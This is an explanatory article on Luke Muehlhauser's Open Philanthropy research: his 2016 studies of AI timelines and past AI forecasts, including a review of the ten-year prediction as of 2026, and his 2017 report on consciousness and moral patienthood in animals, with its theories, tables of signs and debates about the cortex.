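# Luke Muehlhauser's research for Open Philanthropy on AI forecasts and moral patienthood

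## The funder's question and the 2016 studies of AI forecasts

Between 2016 and 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the American grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published a series of studies to guide spending. He asked what could be learned from past forecasts about artificial intelligence, which animals and other beings are conscious and so might matter morally, and whether anyone can usefully forecast events ten or more years ahead.

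Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025), it had acted mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history. By the time of the name change, it was also working with other donors and had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. It compares causes on three criteria (Coefficient Giving 2025): importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much additional philanthropic money could achieve).

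Muehlhauser had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. He told its supporters in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015) that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, starting that June. He now leads the funder's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*.

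The importance of work on AI and on animals is hard to judge. How much to spend on a problem depends partly on whether it may arrive in fifteen years or two hundred, so the funder needed AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. By "transformative" he meant AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added that without this estimate AI risk would probably still be a focus area, but a lower priority. Similarly, a funder cannot say how many individuals a grant for chickens or fish helps until it has decided whether these animals are moral patients, beings whose interests merit moral concern for their own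 sake. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, gave this as the reason for his work on consciousness.

### The timelines study

Muehlhauser studied AI forecasts before he studied moral patienthood. Muehlhauser (2016) did no literature search for his study of AI timelines. He had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011, and he relied heavily on AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about such forecasts.

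He began by fixing what there was to forecast. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human worker. Muehlhauser sharpened this into four conditions. The machine must

- handle 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists,
- perform each at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do it,
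- need no more than six months of training, and
- cost no more than 10,000 times what that person costs.

The last condition is very loose. A machine that did the work of a $50,000-a-year clerk for $500 million a year would pass.

Only one of the existing expert surveys seemed to him well enough designed to use. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked several groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science went on without major disruption. Muehlhauser used the answers from one group, drawn from the hundred most-cited living AI scientists:

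| Chance that HLMI exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The gap between the columns comes from respondents who named very late dates. The numbers also come from few people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which reports a later and larger survey, notes that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were from the most-cited group, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and might be expected to be enthusiastic about it. Karnofsky also complained that people answering such surveys mostly give off-the-cuff replies without breaking the problem into parts.

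Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. A shorter forecast seems rash when nobody can see how to build the technology, and a longer one seems overconfident unless someone can name an obstacle. Judging by eye from a chart of published forecasts, he thought the median forecast had moved about a year later with each passing year, which is what this habit would produce.

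The other common method extrapolates computing power. A forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, projects the price of computation forward, and finds the year when that much will become affordable. Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and good algorithms can make up for weak hardware. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck, but the adjustments he had seen for the difficulty of software all looked like guesses. The extrapolations agreed rather closely with the experts' forecasts, but he suspected that the extrapolations had influenced the experts.

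He may have been too hard on the method. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, records that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used it in about 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, a date that looks respectable at the end of 2026. It also records that the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method to predict 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999.

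Muehlhauser concluded that people knew "very little" about AI timelines. His own 70% confidence interval ran from roughly 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. He had also noticed in conversation that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, such as the significance of past failures, their overall estimate rarely moved. He allowed that the same might be true of his own estimate.

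### The record of past forecasts

The companion study, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), examined those past failures. It tested the common objection that people should trust today's forecasts less because AI researchers have promised human-level machines before and been wrong. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field, then tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context. He also tried to imagine how he would have reacted to them at the time. He described the work as incomplete and non-systematic.

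He drew five conclusions. AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, though later writers exaggerate some of its best-known examples. After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was about narrow commercial programs. The published forecasts come from a small set of social circles. He could not be sure that the critics of the early optimism would have persuaded him.

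The early optimism was real. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to around 1994. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But two of the most quoted examples turned out to be more complicated than their reputation suggests.

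The first is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do." It comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore found it unclear whether Simon was talking about HLMI at all.

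The context helps Simon less than that. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can keep it in work that machines do better in absolute terms. Simon made this distinction himself, saying what machines could do "technologically" and then what people would go on doing "economically". Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI allows a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as a human, so a machine that could do every job but was too expensive to employ would still count. Read in full, Simon did not expect mass replacement of workers by 1980, but he still seems to have expected machines to be capable of doing the work by then, and he was wrong about that.

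The second example is weaker historical evidence. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied it at once, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach for the article, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said the Stanford group had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems during his visit. The article has errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could roam the moon for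 months without direction from earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

It is harder to establish what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said he had shared the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who put the arrival of an intelligent system somewhere between four and four hundred years away. The earliest remark of that kind by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, and Minsky's earliest endorsement of it from 1981. McCarthy was giving a range of five to five hundred years by the spring of 1972, which is closer to 1970 but still later. Minsky's reputation for optimism does not depend on the *Life* article, because he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The disputed quotation should be dropped or carry a warning wherever it appears, but Minsky can still be described as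 an optimist about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cited the *Life* article as their example of the claim that AI was just around the corner.

Famous quotations are a poor sample of opinion. A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a broader one. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that little is known about the method, or even whether Donald Michie, who reported the poll, ran it himself.

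Katja Grace had already concluded from this poll, in AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, that researchers had not simply kept predicting "twenty years" every year since the field began. (She thanked Muehlhauser for suggesting the inquiry, so their readings of the poll are not independent.) The poll supports her on that point, but it is weaker evidence that the field was not too optimistic. About 59% of the respondents expected HLMI too soon, since they predicted it within fifty years of 1972 and it had not arrived by 2022.

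Historians disagree about when optimism about AI faded. Some date the first "AI winter" to about 1973, when American military funding fell and a critical report led the British government to end most of its support. But Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The sources Muehlhauser read agreed, though, that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the general problem was.

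Funding then returned, this time for expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's decision rules in one narrow area. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. A second wave of hype about human-level machines should have produced forecasts of them, but a search for published predictions found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from computer power, with no visible link to expert systems. Senior researchers also warned against excess during the boom, and at a panel in 1984 they coined the phrase "AI winter" for something to avoid. Muehlhauser called the evidence mixed, but he seems right that the boom was not driven by hype about human-level machines.

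That search had produced a collection of 65 forecasts, which writers on AI often used to look for patterns. He sorted it into four groups: 5 forecasts from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The last figure should almost certainly be 19, because the first three groups total 46, about 70% of 65, and he gives that share elsewhere on the page. The figure was still 29 in July 2026.

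The slip does not affect his point that the collection is narrow. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled it, MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders was among the futurists. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until the year before, thought that people from other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

### Would he have been fooled?

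Muehlhauser wanted to know whether someone in his own job, advising a large funder in the 1960s, would have had good reason to doubt Simon's and Minsky's forecasts about AI, so he reviewed the arguments of sceptics at the time.

In a 1961 book against AI, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gave up on the book after four chapters, having found no answer in it to the obvious reply that if a human brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, a machine could be too.

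The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected little from a man who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading the report, he judged its criticisms of the AI methods of the time largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and when they did they often misstated it. Although Dreyfus was his most important source, Muehlhauser did not explain which of the arguments had impressed him or why, and referred readers to the original.

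Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is the easiest of the sceptics to assess because his words are on the record. He attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name. In 1961 he said that computers were good at long numerical calculations but bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and that progress on these might need a different type of machine, one in which no single component has a simple function. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. He did expect remarkable advances in some kinds of programming within ten or twenty years.

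At the same 1961 event, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, gave a cautious lecture on computers after saying he was no expert on them. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered bets on what an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might one day do with the right program. Pierce, who did not change his mind, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

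Muehlhauser thought that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with optimists, he might well have come to share their optimism. If he had spent more than 40 hours and aimed to make a serious estimate, he thought he would probably have reached a view close to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

The hours are guesses with no data behind them, and hindsight is a wider problem. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the Dartmouth proposal, warns that people come to see past events as inevitable and even misremember their own forecasts, so anyone judging an old prediction must set aside everything that has happened since. Muehlhauser knew he could not do this fully, and said he would never know how Dreyfus reads to someone ignorant of the next fifty years. He also had help choosing whom to read, whereas an analyst in 1965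 would have met Taube and Dreyfus as two outsiders attacking a prestigious field and might have read only Taube.

Pierce's reaction is a different kind of evidence because it was real, not imagined. He was a technically trained outsider who heard the optimists' case directly from them and publicly rejected it in 1961, so a competent listener could doubt it at the time. Nobody can find out whether Muehlhauser would have shared that doubt, but the argument about overhype does not depend on the answer.

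Muehlhauser's review mostly weakens the argument that AI forecasts should be discounted because AI was overhyped before. That argument suggests a repeated cycle, from which one could work out a standard discount. He found one episode of failed optimism about human-level machines, led by a handful of prominent people whom many colleagues did not follow, and then a commercial boom focused on something else. The first episode shows that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades about their own field, which is a good reason to distrust a confident date based on a founder's enthusiasm. But it is little help in deciding how far to adjust a forecast made fifty years later, by different people, about different methods. It also doesn't show that the 2016 forecasts were sound. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical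 disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and this dispute fits their description. Open Philanthropy's leaders cited both studies but based their own view of timelines mainly on other grounds.

### The ten-year prediction in 2026

Muehlhauser made one firm prediction in the timelines study. He would "confidently predict we won't have HLMI in 10 years" because AI systems lacked too many abilities, such as hierarchical planning and long-term memory, though he admitted that the judgment came largely from his gut. This confidence is slightly at odds with his 70% interval of 10 to 120 years. If he split the remaining 30% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave HLMI about a 15% chance of arriving within the decade.

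The ten years ended in mid-2026, and by his definition he was right. AI systems can now finish software tasks that take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). But even forecasters who expect rapid progress think the full automation of programming is still to come. In an update by the AI Futures Project (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later update shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Programming is also just one line of work, and the definition covers 95% of the Bureau's list, which includes roofers, nurses and electricians.

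That verdict depends largely on the manual trades. Muehlhauser had pointed out in 2016 that someone worried about losing control of AI would instead want to test whether AI could, at any cost, match a worker in the 90th percentile in a few occupations such as AI research, computer security and intelligence analysis. By the end of the decade, AI had come much closer to passing that test. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, had worked mostly on global health and doubted at first that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted the recent past much more accurately than he had.

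## The 2017 report's search for signs of consciousness

In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) asked which types of beings are moral patients. Besides animals, his possible cases included people in a persistent vegetative state, third-trimester fetuses, self-driving cars, companies, and the nervous system of the human gut, which would keep running digestion even if its main link to the brain were cut. Answers to this question can't be checked the way an AI forecast can once its date has passed, because there is no agreed way to tell from the outside whether, for example, a chicken is conscious.

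In *Hi, I’m Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness*, a public question session held three weeks after publication, Muehlhauser (2017) estimated that the work took more than 800 hours. The report is about 140,000 words long, and he was not a specialist in any of the fields it covers. When he studied behavioural treatments for insomnia, he knew to read randomised trials of them, but experts on consciousness disagree about what counts as evidence, so he sampled many kinds. He wanted to see whether he could convince himself, and did not expect to convince the experts of anything that was not already obvious.

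### One criterion, defined by example

Philosophers have proposed many criteria for being a moral patient, but Muehlhauser examined only phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. He thought it was perhaps the most widely endorsed criterion, especially among consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. He thought their theories fit most easily with a funder's aim of doing as much good as possible. He was also more confident in this criterion than in any other. He set aside sophisticated abilities such as rational agency and self-awareness, the potential to develop them (which a human fetus has), simpler abilities such as learning and memory, and membership of a group such as the human species. He also left for later the question of moral weight, or how much one patient's interests count against another's.

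The most important omission is valence, the quality of feeling good or bad. Muehlhauser suspected that he might have no moral concern for a creature whose experiences were all neutral, so by his values a fish could be conscious without being a moral patient.

A participant in the question session asked why Muehlhauser's work rested on his personal preferences instead of a direct inquiry into moral status. He replied that he did not believe in objective values, so the inquiry was partly a forecast of what he would care about if he knew more and had longer to think. He said that people with other views of ethics could still use the empirical parts. They can, but his moral choice to focus on consciousness determined which evidence he looked for.

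Muehlhauser defined phenomenal consciousness by example, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The conscious examples include sights, vivid emotions and dreams. The unconscious ones include the release of growth hormone and the brain's reaction to an image that is masked before the viewer can notice it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious thing that the conscious examples share and the others lack. Muehlhauser added an example from his teens, when he would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and notice nothing until the play ended about five seconds later and he felt a rush of pain. The pain was conscious, but as far as he knows, whatever his nervous system did with the injury before then was unconscious.

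He allowed that some part of his brain may have felt the pain during the five seconds, before he could notice and report it. Such experiences, which a person cannot access through introspection, are called hidden qualia. If they exist, they weaken every argument that starts from what people do "unconsciously".

### Four assumptions and their critics

Muehlhauser made four assumptions about consciousness that he had found persuasive before he began, and he did not argue for them. Two of them are physicalism, the view that physical processes fully explain consciousness, and functionalism, the view that anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of.

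Illusionism is the view that some seemingly central features of experience are illusions. Muehlhauser compared these illusions to the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors, yet people see no gap. Scientists therefore need to explain why vision seems continuous, not how it is continuous. Similarly, experiences seem to have an inner quality that no account of mechanisms could explain. He thought science should explain why they seem that way, though he did not deny that pain is real.

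His last assumption was that consciousness has fuzzy boundaries, both between beings and between processes within one brain. He expected it to turn out more like life than like water. Chemists found a formula for water, which makes it fairly easy to say what counts as water, but biologists found no such formula for life, and viruses are still a borderline case.

Muehlhauser was confident about physicalism and functionalism but thought they hardly affected his answer, except by ruling out some ways of reaching panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all reality. He wasn't sure that illusionism had much effect either. He was moderately confident in fuzziness, which makes the question hard even to state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared asking whether all mammals are probably conscious to asking whether any birds are wise.

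Functionalism may matter more than Muehlhauser allowed. The philosopher John Searle objected that its conditions are far too easy to satisfy. The molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the steps of a word-processing program, so the wall counts as running the program. By the same reasoning, it might count as running a mind. Muehlhauser thought this was perhaps the most compelling objection he had seen, and said in the question session that he had no preferred answer and was not confident that a satisfying one would ever appear. Without an answer, a functionalist cannot say which systems carry out the right process, which is what Muehlhauser was trying to find out.

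Another participant asked about the "China brain", a thought experiment in which the people of China pass messages as neurons do. Muehlhauser answered that the function of consciousness is probably so complicated that a population carrying it out would no longer be recognisable as China's. This may explain why the example misleads people. He still accepted that such a system would be conscious, and his answer gives anyone who finds that absurd no new reason to accept it.

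Searle also rejected illusionism. He wrote that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality", so if it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain. Muehlhauser answered with cases of people who are badly wrong about their own minds. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. He also expected that many people, if they pictured the front of their home, would soon become unsure whether the image had definite colours or any depth. These cases show that introspection is unreliable about abilities and details, but they are weaker evidence that it is wrong about the basic nature of experience, which is the point in dispute.

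The neuroscientists Marinsek and Gazzaniga had a more practical complaint, which was that illusionists had not shown how the brain produces the illusion. Calling a magic trick an illusion is much easier than showing how the magician did it. Muehlhauser agreed that this work remained to be done. Keith Frankish, the philosopher whose papers had most strengthened Muehlhauser's confidence in illusionism, told him that the gap matters a great deal for animals. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), Frankish divides illusionism into a negative claim, that experience has no intrinsic subjectivity, and a positive account of what produces the illusion. The negative claim rules out panpsychism but is compatible with many views about which animals are conscious, and almost everything else depends on the positive account.

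Frankish suggested relying less on the word "consciousness". A funder could ask what abilities fish have and what preferences they show, rather than whether they feel pain, and then decide what moral status they should have. He thought a being matters morally only if it has preferences about its own internal states. A chess computer can be said to "prefer" winning, but it has no preference about its own condition. Frankish's suggestion fits the idea that consciousness has fuzzy boundaries, and Muehlhauser expected science to break consciousness down into many separate capacities. He reluctantly kept the word because nobody had yet done so.

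Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute shared Muehlhauser's assumptions of physicalism, functionalism and fuzzy boundaries, but reached a much more inclusive conclusion. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), he treats consciousness as a cluster of features that everything resembles to some degree. He argues that even an electron fits the concept very slightly, and that the combined moral weight of the universe's roughly 10^80 electrons might matter. Muehlhauser replied that someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel slight affection for sea slugs just because slugs are not infinitely different from buildings.

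Tomasik accepted this for ordinary speech, but he thought that an agent trying to maximise something would have to decide how to count the borderline cases, because there might be enormous numbers of them. Muehlhauser's example is a good reason not to call an electron conscious, but it doesn't establish where moral concern should stop. The two might still agree in practice if Tomasik rounded very small weights down to zero.

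### Theories of consciousness

The most direct way to find out which kinds of beings and systems are conscious, which Muehlhauser called the distribution question, is to apply a theory of consciousness to them. His main example was the philosopher Michael Tye's PANIC theory. According to Tye, a mental state is conscious if it has Poised, Abstract, Nonconceptual, Intentional Content:

- Intentional content is information about something, such as the information a picture carries about a flower.
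- It is poised if it is ready to affect beliefs and desires, as a feeling of hunger can create a desire to eat.
- It is abstract if it represents general features and not particular objects. Someone can hallucinate an apple when there is no apple.
- It is nonconceptual if it is more detailed than the person's concepts. People can tell apart many shades of red that they have no separate concepts for.

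Tye used the theory to explain blindsight. Some people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when forced to guess, they can often tell whether an X or an O is there. The information guides their guesses, but they don't believe the guesses. On Tye's theory, the information is therefore not poised, so they don't consciously experience the letter.

Muehlhauser wanted to know what "belief" means here, if it excludes these guesses but includes other weakly held impressions. He also wanted precise, testable predictions. Tye concluded that some insects are clearly conscious. Muehlhauser thought the theory also seemed to imply that some webcams are conscious, though he suspected Tye would disagree.

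Muehlhauser had similar complaints about the better-known theories. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, and he asked why sharing information should produce an experience. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a mathematical measure of how integrated a system's information is, which implies that some very simple networks have enormous amounts of consciousness. He suggested asking whether engineers could use a theory to build a conscious robot whose consciousness caused it to say it was conscious.

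This is a demanding test, and it favours illusionists, Muehlhauser's own side. He thought that the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory went further than most, largely because it explains why people believe that their minds are more than physical. Illusionists see that belief as one of the main things to explain. Supporters of integrated information theory start from the properties of experience and hold that two systems can work identically although only one is conscious, so they have little reason to accept a test based on what a robot does and says. Muehlhauser's more general argument doesn't depend on the test. If researchers were converging, he would expect them to have discarded many theories over the previous few decades, but the number seemed to keep growing, though he had not counted them.

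### The table of possible signs

Without a theory, people usually argue by analogy. They know that they are conscious and infer that other humans are too, because other humans behave similarly and have similar brains. Muehlhauser called the traits used in such arguments potentially consciousness-indicating features (PCIFs). He drew up a table of about forty, covering anatomy, responses to injury and behaviours such as play, grief, tool use and deception. He looked for them in seven animals, including humans, as well as in the bacterium *E. coli* and the human gut's nervous system. In another column, he recorded whether humans sometimes do the same thing unconsciously.

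These are some of his entries, with a question mark where he was unsure. A nociceptor is a sensor that responds to damaging events such as burns.

| | Millions of years since common ancestor with humans | Neurons in brain (millions) | Central nervous system | Nociceptors | Describes its experiences to scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | n/a | 86,060 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | 6.7 | Unavailable | Yes | Yes | No |
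| Cow | 96.5 | Unavailable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chicken | 311.9 | about 221 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | Unavailable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gazami crab | 796.6 | Unavailable | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Common fruit fly | 796.6 | 0.12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *E. coli* | 4,290 | n/a | No | Yes? | No |
| Human gut's nervous system | n/a | 400 (in the gut) | n/a | Yes? | No |

Muehlhauser left most of the table blank for lack of time, and often filled a cell from a single study he had not read closely. So he drew few conclusions from the table about particular animals, but making it left him doubtful about arguments by analogy in general.

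Humans can do many of these things without awareness. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who fell silent mid-sentence during an epileptic seizure, then picked up a cup, drank from it and walked to the door without responding to his name. A fish might live its whole life in a similar state. Other traits occur in things that few people consider conscious. The gut has nearly twice as many neurons as a chicken's brain, a slime mould with no neurons can solve mazes, and short computer programs have several of the traits. Muehlhauser also expected that many of the animal studies would not produce the same results if repeated carefully.

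A defender of analogy could fairly reply that no single trait has to be decisive. A trout has nociceptors, a brain and a fairly recent common ancestor with humans, while a slime mould shares only a few such features. But this reply requires some way of deciding which traits count. The philosopher Gary Varner illustrated the problem with the bad argument that cattle probably hatch from eggs because turkeys do, and both are warm-blooded animals that people eat. People know why this fails because they understand reproduction, but they have no comparable understanding of consciousness, and Muehlhauser had just rejected the theories that might have supplied it. Hidden qualia also weaken his objection, since the "unconscious" behaviour might involve experiences that the person cannot report.

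### Does consciousness require a cortex?

Muehlhauser also looked for something that every conscious being must have. One candidate he examined was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Mammals have a well-developed cortex, while fish have nothing that closely resembles it. If consciousness required a cortex, a funder could rule out fish without a full theory of consciousness.

Those who think consciousness requires a cortex argue that people are aware of activity in parts of the cortex but not elsewhere in the brain, and that severe damage to the cortex seems to abolish consciousness. Muehlhauser studied the evidence from vision. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner argue that the brain processes sight in two largely separate streams. The ventral stream identifies objects and usually leads to conscious experience, while the dorsal stream guides movement and does not.

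Their best-known patient, whom they call Dee Fletcher, lost the ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. She could not tell whether a pencil was upright or level, but she turned her hand correctly when she reached out to grasp it. She did no better than chance when the researchers asked her to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, yet she had no difficulty posting the card through it. People with optic ataxia, by contrast, can describe an object well but fumble when they reach for it.

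Muehlhauser thought the two-stream account had a good chance of being true and a good chance of being quite mistaken, partly because some neurons in each stream seem to do the other's job. Even if the account is true, it is limited evidence that consciousness requires a cortex. Both streams run through the cortex, so the contrast between them shows only that cortical processing can be unconscious. Supporters of the requirement would need similar results for pain, emotion and memory, and he had not checked whether such results exist.

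The main evidence on the other side comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of their cerebral hemispheres missing. The neuroscientist Björn Merker reported in 2007 that they smile, laugh, cry, and prefer familiar people and toys. In a later survey of 108 main caregivers of children with the condition, 94% thought their child could feel pain and 88% said the child took turns with them in play. But the children cannot describe their experiences, they usually have some cortex left, and other parts of a young brain may take over work that the cortex normally does. The survey also measures what caregivers believe, and people who love a child may read more into the child's behaviour than a stranger would.

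The case of Mike, a Colorado chicken, is just as ambiguous. A farmer beheaded him in 1945 but left most of his brain stem, and he lived for another 18 months, trying to preen and crow. People who think consciousness requires a cortex can say Mike shows how much an animal can do without experience, while those who disagree can say he shows that a brain stem is enough for consciousness.

Evidence about humans may not settle whether other animals need a cortex to be conscious. Mallatt and Feinberg have proposed that consciousness moved from the tectum, an older part of the brain, to the cortex as mammals evolved. If so, fish could still be conscious through the tectum. Muehlhauser found the case for requiring a cortex unconvincing, though further research could strengthen it. His conclusion removed one reason for treating fish very differently from chickens, but it was not evidence that fish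 are conscious.

### Four general considerations

Since none of these methods gave him a clear answer, Muehlhauser's views depended heavily on four broader considerations. He had no formula for combining them.

Muehlhauser doubted that intelligent behaviour requires consciousness, which inclined him to think consciousness is rare. AI researchers had built programs that beat people at Go without first understanding how consciousness works. In principle, a lookup table could replace a brain by listing the right response to every possible input. A table for conversations of only twenty remarks, each ten words long and drawn from an 850-word vocabulary, would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. A table for a whole brain could not fit in the observable universe. If it existed, it would behave exactly like a person, but he thought it would not be conscious.

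His other example was less extreme. Suppose consciousness requires one part of the brain to pass information in its natural form to a second part. Now suppose the first part encrypts the information, the second works on it without decrypting it (which fully homomorphic encryption makes possible), and a third decrypts the result. The person would behave as before and still talk about having experiences, but would have none.

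The example assumes that consciousness depends on the form of the information at that one step, and nobody knows whether it does. Frankish, discussing small test programs, thought that moral intuitions respond to what a program does, internally and externally, much more than to such low-level details. Muehlhauser also admitted that changes like these would be very unlikely to evolve. The examples are therefore a good reason not to treat clever behaviour as proof of consciousness, especially in software. They give less reason for doubt about mammals, whose brains resemble human ones, and Muehlhauser thought it more reasonable than not to assume that mammals are conscious.

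The more complex consciousness is, the fewer beings are likely to have it. Under panpsychism, it is as simple as possible and therefore universal. Theories like Tye's require more but still allow it in many animals. Higher-order theories are stricter, because they require the mind to represent its own states as well as the world. Muehlhauser leaned towards these. The dorsal stream seems to do roughly what Tye's theory requires, yet it appears to be unconscious, which suggests that something more is necessary.

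But hidden qualia could undermine that argument too. Peter Carruthers, a leading defender of higher-order theories for decades, abandoned those theories in 2017. Muehlhauser also suspected that even a complicated form of consciousness might fit into an insect's small nervous system, in which case complexity would be a poor guide to which animals lack consciousness.

Muehlhauser became more inclined to think that consciousness is widespread because researchers kept discovering sophisticated behaviour in animals. They had reported insects using tools, fish inferring their social rank from watching others, and western scrub-jays planning for future days. He distrusted many of these studies, which often use few animals and poor controls. But he doubted that wishful thinking explained the whole trend, because for most of the twentieth century researchers had been reluctant to credit animals with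 complex abilities. Even Clive Wynne, a psychologist so cautious that he avoids speaking of animal "thought", accepts many of the findings. Muehlhauser guessed that the trend would survive even if 60% of the findings Wynne accepts failed to replicate.

The trend is probably real, but it is evidence of consciousness only if clever behaviour is. Finding such behaviour in more and more simple creatures could mean that they are conscious, or that the behaviour requires less consciousness than people thought. Muehlhauser's doubts about intelligent behaviour as evidence of consciousness favour the second conclusion.

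Finally, people readily see human minds where there are none, even in moving geometric shapes, and Muehlhauser thought correcting for this should make consciousness seem rarer. The biologist H. S. Jennings believed that if amoebas were as large as dogs, people would assume they were conscious. People also tend to imagine that an animal's experience is like their own, but without the sophisticated reasoning. Dennett gave the example of a rabbit that learns to fear something while one of its eyes is covered. If the patch is moved to the other eye, the rabbit is no longer afraid. This suggests that a rabbit's experience, if it has any, is very unlike a human's, but it doesn't suggest that rabbits have no experience.

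The same habit can also make people deny consciousness. Muehlhauser described a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked "nonchalant" to him, and his first intuition was that it could not be conscious, because otherwise it would be writhing in agony. He then reflected that a crab in agony might look like that.

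## The 2017 report's probabilities, its test programs and its effect on grants

Muehlhauser finished his search without a satisfying theory of consciousness, a list of signs he trusted, or a part of the brain that every conscious being must have. For each species, he still guessed the probability that a normal adult is conscious in the sense he had defined by example, and the probability that it has a kind of consciousness he would intuitively care about. The table shows these figures beside his quick ratings of the animals' brains and behaviour.

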